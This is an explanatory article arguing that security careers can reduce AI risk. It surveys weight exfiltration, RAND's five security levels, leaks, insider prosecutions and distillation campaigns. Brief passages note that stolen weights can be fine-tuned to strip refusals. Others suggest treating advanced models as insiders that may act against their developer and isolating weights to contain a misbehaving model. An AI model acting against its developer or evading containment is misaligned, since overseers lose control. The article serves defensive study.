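# Information security careers as a way to reduce AI risk

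## Why would a security career reduce AI risk?

Information security is the protection of information and computer systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, alteration or destruction. People who work in it defend banks, hospitals, ministries and software companies against criminals and spies. Since 2019, several writers have argued that some of these workers should defend the developers of advanced AI, because the theft of a powerful AI model could lead to a catastrophe. Many of these writers have ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how people can do the most good with their money and careers. They use the term global catastrophic risks (GCRs) for risks of worldwide harm, such as those from engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

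### What a thief would take

A language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them after each batch of text so that the model predicts the text slightly better. Further training turns the model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) on servers they control and sell access to the models' answers. An outsider who wants those weights has to exfiltrate them, which means copying them out of a protected system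 without permission.

Model weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher who has studied how to protect weights, compared the costs of training and running models in an interview included in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), compiled by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and infrastructure. Running such a model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending as much as GPT-4's training run cost. Nevo added that the thief would also need to know the model's exact architecture and have some skill in machine learning, but considered these minor obstacles compared with training a model from scratch.

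Only small models fit in a couple of gigabytes and run well on ordinary laptops. Nova DasSarma, then in charge of security at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that the weights were a couple of gigabytes and cost millions to produce, and the 80,000 Hours summary of the episode added that such models run well on ordinary laptops. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which still fits on a portable drive, but it needs a group of specialised chips to run. Fewer thieves could therefore use a frontier model at full strength, though the need for chips hardly rules out a state or a large company.

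Someone who steals a model's weights can get around its safety measures. A developer can monitor what customers ask and block some requests, but only on its own servers, and a thief would run the model on others. The refusals that a model learned in training are stored in the weights, but the thief can change the weights by fine-tuning, a short additional round of training on chosen examples. In the same compilation, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said that a thief can train out whatever a developer did to make a model behave well. Nevo was asked whether a stolen model would soon lose its value as better ones appeared. He thought it might for economic competition between countries, but not for someone who wants to do something terrible that the stolen model already makes possible.

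### The 2019 argument

The case for a career in this area goes back to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy and wrote in a personal capacity. They were concerned with future systems that would transform society or match human abilities across the board (the second kind is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Their reasoning runs in four steps:

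1. As AI improves, states and other attackers will mount increasingly sophisticated and well-funded cyberattacks on the leading projects in order to steal their technology.
2. Unless skilled security teams stop them, such attacks raise the odds that a malicious or incautious actor will be the first to deploy a transformative system, having acquired it by theft.
3. The attacks also intensify and destabilise races between developers. Hasty deployment leaves too little time for robustness checks and for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.
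4. A member of such a security team could therefore do a lot of good, provided they are better than the person who would otherwise hold the post, or understand the safety and security problem better.

Zabel and Muehlhauser do not explain how theft affects a race, but the mechanism is easy to infer. A company with a year's lead can spend some of that year on testing. If a rival can copy its model at any moment, the lead may disappear, so the company has a reason to deploy while it is still ahead. A successful theft also immediately turns a distant follower into a close competitor.

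The argument depends heavily on the condition in the fourth step. A rich AI company will fill its security posts anyway, so the benefit of taking one is the difference between the work of the person who takes it and the work of whoever would otherwise have been hired. Writers on careers call this counterfactual impact. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people who care about catastrophic risk to work on different problems from equally talented ordinary hires. Such people might put relatively more effort into defending against states and into problems specific to very advanced AI. They could also influence the project more generally by adding to the demand for work on accidents as well as misuse.

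This whole argument rests on plausibility. The post doesn't estimate the probability of theft or how much one good engineer would lower it. It describes concern about theft as common among people who had studied AI strategy for several years, though they disagreed about the details and the relative size of the risks.

They saw uses for security skills in research too. Some researchers thought the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system can fail, was important for alignment research in general. Others hoped new cryptographic methods would let rival companies or states prove to one another how they were using their computing power without revealing everything else. The post makes a similar case for biosecurity, where a study of weak points in pandemic defences could help an attacker who obtained it.

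### Why ordinary security might not be enough

In May 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the technical side of this argument more concrete. They started from the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could get in. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had 31 authors. Each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. The code runs on a cloud provider's machines, under an operating system whose core alone contains over 20 million lines of code, and a public interface connects the finished model to the outside world. A malicious browser plug-in on one laptop could leak source code. Attackers can also trick an employee into typing a password on a fake page, or persuade the help desk to reset it.

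Ladish and Heim also counted AI companies' suppliers of chips, software and cloud services as targets, because an attacker who cannot get into an AI company may get into one of its suppliers. A country under an export ban also has reason to steal a supplier's designs. They thought AI governance researchers could become targets if a state believed those researchers held strategic information.

The two authors distinguished criminals from state actors, meaning government agencies and the groups that hack or spy for them. They thought protecting an AI project against ordinary criminals was difficult but not extraordinarily so, while protecting it against states was extremely difficult. They expected states to attack, whether for military advantage, for commercially valuable technology, or out of fear that a rival would reach AGI first. A state may act on such beliefs about AI even if they are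 wrong.

The motive for stealing AI models is now easy to document. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reported that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with their government's awareness. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It copies abilities without access to the weights, so the advisory is evidence that these companies want the abilities of American models, but not that they have broken in to steal them.

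The record of keeping secrets under this kind of pressure is poor. Ladish and Heim cited the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, and the Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. They also gave examples that required far less of the attacker. In 2020 hackers, probably teenagers, manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole files from the chip designer Nvidia. American officials also suspect that hackers tied to China used AI tools to enter sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

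Ladish and Heim therefore concluded that a safe path to AGI would take "extraordinary" effort in information security. They did not set out a full programme, but suggested starting with up-to-date devices, encryption, strong login checks, staff training and background checks, and starting early because security is hard to add to a finished system. Some readers doubted that these measures would stop the best-resourced states, which can recruit insiders or tamper with supplies, and thought that treaties or deterrence would also be needed. The reply from Ladish and Heim's side was that whether anyone could secure AGI development was an open question, and worth testing because many plans for safe AI would fail if the answer was no.

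### A defender's account

In an interview with 80,000 Hours from the same spring, DasSarma discussed trade-offs she had to make herself as Anthropic's lead systems architect, responsible for both its computing infrastructure and its security. She explained that the more attackers a company defends against, the less usable its systems become, and the harder it is for staff to work fast and collaborate. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, brought up the cryptographic keys that help secure the internet's address system, which are kept in a vault that several keyholders must open together. This works because the keys are small and seldom needed. DasSarma recommended something similar for old copies of a model, in encrypted storage where restoring a copy takes hours and sets off an alarm. A model that answers customers all day can't be locked away like this, because it has to stay on running machines.

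To protect models in use, she relied on limiting access to the weights and detecting unusual behaviour. For example, software should raise an alert if all employees are in San Francisco and somebody opens files from Omaha. To reduce the insider threat, in which someone with legitimate access steals or leaks material, she suggested background checks, a small organisation and staff who share its aims. These measures catch some attackers and slow others down. When Wiblin suggested that nothing could reliably stop a really advanced, well-funded adversary, she replied, "I think that's kind of right." She described an attack on iPhones that exploited a flaw in an image-compression format and required no action by the victim. She still thought social attacks worked best, and their target could be a guard whose phone connects to the office wifi, not just a senior engineer. She thought AGI produced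 "in our kitchen" in 2022 would be stolen, but that a company with more years to prepare could build much more secure systems.

Ladish and Heim, whose post came out within weeks of DasSarma's interview, believed that good practice could have prevented the Nvidia theft or made it much more expensive. DasSarma thought it was probably not preventable in so large an organisation. She also doubted that the thieves could do much with chip designs, since making chips takes factories and rare engineers. Stolen model weights are worse in this respect, because the thief needs no comparable manufacturing step to use them.

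Her pessimism about state attackers still holds. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies fall short of the security levels RAND considers necessary against states. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed the company without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic stated in its own August 2026 risk report that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer does better.

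In 2022, Wiblin asked whether companies that cannot protect their models should stop training ones whose leak would be disastrous. DasSarma granted that the difficulty of protecting such models was a reason not to train them. But she said people are tempted to build powerful models anyway, so she wanted to develop the tools to defend them. She said a company can keep a model contained for longer if it notices an attack in progress. She also said an American ban would only drive out the researchers who care about safety.

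This answer justifies an employee's choice better than the company's. Someone who takes it as given that a company will train the model can reasonably try to make theft harder, but the answer does less to justify the company's decision to train it, since each developer can point to the others. When Wiblin raised a similar challenge, Karnofsky replied that abstaining is not a plan unless the whole world agrees to it permanently. He also rejected the idea that a defence is worthless if a state can eventually beat it, because an attacker who needs extra months, or runs a real risk of getting caught, may arrive too late or not try. Wiblin worried about false comfort, but Karnofsky expected that a large number of good security people would be the ones to tell everybody that the model was not safe, though neither could guarantee that their employers would listen.

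DasSarma said that experience with large systems helps in this work, but she put a creative mindset first. She compared poor security to a tall fence post in the middle of a desert, which an intruder walks around; a good security engineer builds the rest of the fence. Passing a compliance audit can amount to putting up a single post. She advised beginners to practise on "capture the flag" exercises, which are legal hacking puzzles, and to launch a service of their own and see how real users break it. She thought strong software engineers wrongly ruled themselves out because they lacked a background in machine learning, which they could pick up. She did not list a prior concern with catastrophic risk, which the 2019 post had emphasised, among the qualifications for security engineers.

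### The premises

The case for the career needs four things to be true:

1. Theft is likely. Capable attackers must want frontier models enough to go after them, and must stand a fair chance of success if nobody improves the defences.
2. Defence can work. Additional security staff must be able to stop some serious attackers, or delay them long enough to matter, at a cost in usability that a competing company will accept.
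3. Preventing theft reduces risk. The developer has to be a safer holder of the model than the thief, and secrecy must not do greater harm of its own. One reader of Ladish and Heim pointed out that spying can calm a race, if it reveals that a feared rival is far behind.
4. Suitable people are scarce. Zabel and Muehlhauser had struggled to hire a security expert when they wrote, but if AI companies can now find equally good candidates without any appeal to catastrophic risk, one more applicant changes little.

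## What would it take to protect a frontier model's weights?

Whether defence can work depends on the attacker. A setup that stops a teenager with a stolen password may do little against a foreign intelligence service, so a company that describes its models as secure should say which attackers it means. RAND, an American research institute, supplied a common vocabulary for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. The report sorts attackers into five classes and lists the defences that each class would call for.

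### How RAND built its scale

Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts by the count in its methods chapter, though its conclusion says 31. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six worked on information security for national security agencies. The others came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

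- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Most of these attacks have happened. The team included the rest because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several reported cases that never became public. The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. The team then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight attacks scored above 1 only for states, so a company that worries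 only about criminals may be left open to these attacks.

All of this is structured expert judgement. The team did not build a system to each specification and try to steal from it. Its experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. If so, estimates based on public cases are too low, but outsiders cannot check by how much.

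### The five levels

RAND groups attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and calls the matching defences security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption, access controls, two-step login |
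| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside testing, round-the-clock response |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Limits enforced in hardware, four independent layers |
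| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Completely isolated networks, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot open the weights file directly, and instead use software that returns only what they need. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. The company screens people with access every six months and employs at least two dozen security staff, or 5% of its headcount if that is more. Some of these measures hinder safety work. For example, popular software for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, gives users full access to the weights, which SL3 does not allow.

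At SL4, the defender no longer trusts ordinary software and general-purpose machines at critical points. The weights sit on physically separate equipment, and the hardware limits what can leave. RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, but in 2024 the technology was not yet ready for routine use on AI chips.

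Protecting the weights takes many layers of defense because states have stocks of zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. If an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking any given layer and the layers fail independently, the chance of breaking two is 1 in 100, and the chance of breaking four is 1 in 10,000. But a bribed administrator might open several layers at once, so RAND asks companies to test each one as if all the others had already failed. Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chances. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If 20 of those targeted one company and each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded.

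At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Key hardware and software are made in-house or come from an extremely reliable source. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. It also defines SL5 more cautiously than SL4. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it faces, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim the same of an SL5 system.

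### Why size helps the defender

The weights of a frontier model can fill a terabyte or more. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy a terabyte in about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days, which would give the security team much more time to notice.

RAND proposes much tighter limits on outgoing data. In one SL3 arrangement, researchers may run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends back at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to copy out. SL4 applies a hardware limit to every connection out of the protected equipment, so that the total data leaving in a year is at most, for example, 5% of the size of the weights.

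These figures are too optimistic, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still perform decently when each weight takes up 4 bits instead of the more usual 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist partly of "experts", sections that handle different inputs, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together these reductions bring a terabyte down to about 63 gigabytes. With a limit of 50 gigabytes a year, the theft would then take 15 months instead of 20 years. RAND therefore advises companies to set the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than its file. If much smaller models become dangerous, the approach may stop working.

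The limit also affects paying customers. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 400 tokens of text, per second, which is enough for perhaps a few dozen conversations at once. A company could run many such installations, but then it would have many copies of the weights to guard. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.

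### Training methods are harder to protect

A 10-kilobyte note on a better training method passes through even the 1-megabit connection in under a tenth of a second, and an employee can also remember it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to cover algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train and run. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

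The team consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025 and identified 44 attack vectors. Six are specific to insights, including former employees, people who read a screen over someone's shoulder, and conversations designed to draw out information. The experts thought even amateurs could use several routes, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about intelligence gathered from people, including staff who reveal too much in conference talks or casual chats.

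Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But that person can apply it to every later model as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. A rival who had stolen this technique before it was published could have used it to improve each model they trained afterwards.

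The main remedy proposed for protecting research insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold much of it. At level 2, staff informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and level 4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At level 5, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, staff face travel restrictions, and some may have to live on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, so protecting insights probably reduces productivity more than protecting weights does. A company may reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. Protecting insights also requires protecting the weights, because the weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

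### Can anyone keep out a top state?

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed over the details of SL3. Their views on the higher levels ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to thinking that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen employees should have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration, the same trade-off that DasSarma described from experience.

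Readers of Ladish and Heim's 2022 post had also doubted that a company could keep out the strongest states, and Ladish had called it an untested hypothesis. He returned to the question in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), when he was head of the nonprofit Palisade Research. He thought most companies were between SL2 and SL3 but would need SL5, because he expected the top states to make the top AI companies a priority. He still considered securing model weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, since it requires no new fundamental science.

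He was pessimistic because of the incentives. Citing RAND, he said the necessary research and development might take five years, and he guessed full protection would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this would fall behind rivals that did not. Commercial motives might therefore lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but not SL5.

Ladish concluded that governments had to take part. Hired testers can't tell a company whether it would withstand an attack by a top intelligence service, because they are less skilled and aren't allowed to plant spies or tamper with suppliers. States can also provide armed guards and screen staff more thoroughly than employment law allows a company to. But he didn't want governments to take over entirely, because their agencies have suffered serious breaches and struggle to pay top engineers, and he feared what a government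 might do with sole control of a powerful technology. He favoured a partnership between government and industry but had no clear plan for one.

The optimists and pessimists disagree less if the aim is to make theft slow and expensive rather than impossible. Ladish argued that advanced states can break into almost any target but must choose carefully, since using a zero-day may expose it and a replacement can cost millions of dollars. But RAND notes that once a state has built its tools, one more attack is far cheaper than the development cost suggests. Expense will also deter states less from stealing a frontier model than from attacking ordinary targets, because the model is so valuable. Delay is a more dependable benefit, since limits on output and layers of defence can slow even a capable intruder if somebody is watching. That makes a reasonable case for work towards SL3 and SL4, while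 SL5 remains a design that no company has shown to work.

### Where companies stand in 2026

Companies have moved up RAND's scale slowly since Ladish's talk. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, while a few had perhaps begun on SL4 and some were well behind.

In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025). The company had previously defended its weights against opportunistic theft. Anthropic says the new standard is meant to stop "sophisticated non-state attackers", which brings it close to RAND's SL3. The two probably differ on insiders, since RAND's third class of attacker includes disgruntled employees and even senior researchers, while Anthropic says its safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders.

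The security reviews that the Financial Times described in December 2026 point to the same conclusion. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3. These placements are close to Ladish's guess from almost three years earlier, although security teams have grown a great deal since. The estimates may have changed little partly because RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, so as attackers improve, a company has to improve too to stay at the same level.

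Anthropic has explained why it does not promise more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, and when the company wrote the policy in 2023, it expected some of the later safeguards to be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It hoped governments would help by the time it needed them, according to a 2026 statement that MarketNews reprinted. A summary of the 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes slow government action and a political turn towards competitiveness and growth. The summary also applies RAND's phrase "currently not possible" to robust protection against state-level attackers, but RAND said this only of SL5. SL4 should stop most standard state operations, and RAND describes it as costly and disruptive but does not call it impossible. The quotation is therefore not a reason for a company to forgo attempting SL4.

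The most direct attempt at SL5 is the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart leads with Phil Reiner. In May 2025 it had about 40 members from across the industry and wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart doubted that companies could simply copy the methods of secret government programmes, because security clearances take too long, many key engineers are not US citizens, and few want to move to a remote data centre. She suggested that governments reward secure companies with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. It was an open research question whether a model could still serve customers at SL5. Mehta reports that in December 2026 experts were urging stronger safeguards, greater government oversight and more investment.

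### AI as attacker and defender

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skill requires money and people, but AI is weakening that assumption. In 2025, Thiergart described the use of OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the core of the Linux operating system as a new milestone in the threat from AI agents. RAND had warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially over time. If a small group can have a model search for flaws that only experienced specialists used to find, a defence that RAND's experts thought adequate against such groups may no longer be enough.

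In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations called for immediate preparation for AI-driven attacks (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026).

Defenders can use the same abilities. Ladish thought it would be very important to use AI systems in defence, and that they might give defenders an advantage. One possible use is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing only tries examples. RAND's plans for the highest levels call for formal verification of key hardware and systems software. If AI makes such proofs easier to produce, part of SL5 could be achievable sooner than RAND's experts expected.

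A proof about a program's code does not protect against a bribed engineer, a misconfigured server or a tampered delivery of chips. RAND stresses that strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for weak defences against another, and a thief needs only one route. If AI eliminates software flaws, attackers will probably shift towards people and suppliers, where defence is slower and harder to automate.

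AI tools also create new security risks inside the company. Thiergart wants security teams to treat advanced models as a new kind of insider that may act against its developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more mundane risk, that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees secrets from compartments they have no permission to enter. Their level 4 therefore bans AI code assistants that do not run locally.

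## What has been stolen, and does preventing theft make the world safer?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Thieves, leakers and rivals have taken other things from AI companies, including chip designs, staff discussions, millions of model outputs, and weights that the developer had already shared. Better security would have helped in only some of these cases.

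### Weights that leaked after sharing

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 fine-tuning one to follow instructions. In January 2024 another large model appeared online under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model.

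Meta and Mistral had both given their model weights to outsiders whose staff and machines they did not control, so nobody had to break into either company, and stronger defences of their own would not have helped. They could have kept the weights on their own servers and let outsiders use the models through an interface, but some research needs the weights themselves. Mensch said the Mistral copy carried a watermark, which may reveal who leaked a file but can't undo the leak.

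### Hackers from outside

The hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia in 2022, took employees' passwords and company files, and then demanded that Nvidia lift a limit on cryptocurrency mining in its graphics cards. The group usually got in by tricking or bribing employees, so better security practices might have stopped it, as Ladish and Heim believed.

In early 2023, a hacker copied details about OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed it, according to a July 2024 New York Times report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI because no customer data had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Splitting such discussions into smaller groups would have limited what the hacker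 could read, however they got in.

Unauthorised use of a model is a different problem from theft of its weights, because a developer can't disable a stolen copy. In January 2025 Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit against a group that had used customers' stolen access keys, which Microsoft could cancel, to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's cloud. The group had also sold that access to others.

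### Insiders

The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models, but did not include model weights. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

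In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google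 engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Better security would probably have stopped Ding. According to the indictment, he pasted source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A company can block or flag uploads from work laptops to personal accounts. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for eleven months at a company with Google's resources, so a more careful thief might never have been detected.

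OpenAI caught a suspected insider much faster. In October 2026 the FBI arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room (CBS News, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, 2026). Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). According to the Justice Department, staff found the device behind a television about two days after it was installed, and camera footage placed the engineer near a room he was not authorized to enter (relayed in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). He is presumed innocent. Prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" in asking a court to keep him in custody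 (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*), but such ties do not establish that a government sent him. If the allegation is true, security found the device quickly but did not prevent it from being planted.

### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to improve their own. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy ordinary customer could also reach, so a developer has to look for patterns across many accounts to detect the attacks.

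OpenAI made a similar accusation in January 2025, when it said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In replies to reviewers of a paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied that their R1 model had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's training data came from the web and so included some text written by AI. The denial came before Anthropic's accusation and does not address Claude.

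Anthropic calls the campaigns illicit because they broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions, but it describes distillation itself as a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. Better protection of the model weights would not have prevented the copying, since the three companies needed only the answers that Anthropic sells. The relevant defences are identity checks, limits on use and the detection of linked accounts. People with security skills can work on these too, but the work is closer to fighting fraud than to protecting weights.

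### Why silence proves little

No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, which is decent evidence that vandals and criminal gangs haven't stolen any. A vandal would probably publish the file, as happened with LLaMA, and a gang would probably demand a ransom. But a state would run the model privately, and the developer might not notice the theft because it would still have its own copy. Even a developer that noticed might keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about the breach of its forum.

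### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

After the forum breach, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo warning that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He links his dismissal to the memo, but the company does not. That June he published *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is the best-known argument for securing American AI companies as national defence projects.

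Aschenbrenner thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little. He considered it urgent to protect algorithmic secrets, because companies were already developing the methods that later and far more powerful models would use. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Two years of secret progress would then be equivalent to having about ten times as much computing power, and four years to about a hundred times as much. He thought American export controls on chips raised the cost of computing for Chinese developers perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's methods could cancel their effect.

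Protecting the weights would become essential once a model could do AI research by itself. A country that stole such a model could use many copies of it to develop better models, and might catch up even from far behind. Aschenbrenner wanted work on weight security to start at once because it requires new hardware and several rounds of trial and error. Isolating the weights would also help contain a model that did not do what its developer intended.

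He argued that a longer lead would give the leader more time for safety. With a lead of one or two years, it could spend an extra six months on alignment research, or direct its models towards defences against newly invented weapons. If the lead were only one or two months, he expected a breakneck race with no time for either. He accepted that security would slow companies down, perhaps by 10%, and that a single company would fall behind its competitors by going first. But if every American company accepted the delay, the country would still progress at 90% of the rate and keep the resulting advantage, which he preferred to having everything stolen.

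Aschenbrenner thought secrecy was feasible because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. His other example was from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists, who had measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead, though historians dispute how much the error mattered. Secrecy may have delayed Germany, but it failed against the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project.

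### The forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). That period ended in June 2026 without any publicly confirmed leak of this kind. He had cited Ding's arrest, which he thought probably exposed only a small part of the theft taking place. But Ding took his files before Aschenbrenner made this prediction, the files concerned hardware and the software that runs it, and the court did not find that he meant to help the Chinese state.

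Yet a Chinese company did acquire the kind of method Aschenbrenner had in mind. He expected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to help developers keep making progress once they ran short of training text. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained this way to reason at length, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar results in mathematics and coding, and published its weights and method. Apart from the disputed claim of distillation, there is no public evidence that DeepSeek took the method from anyone.

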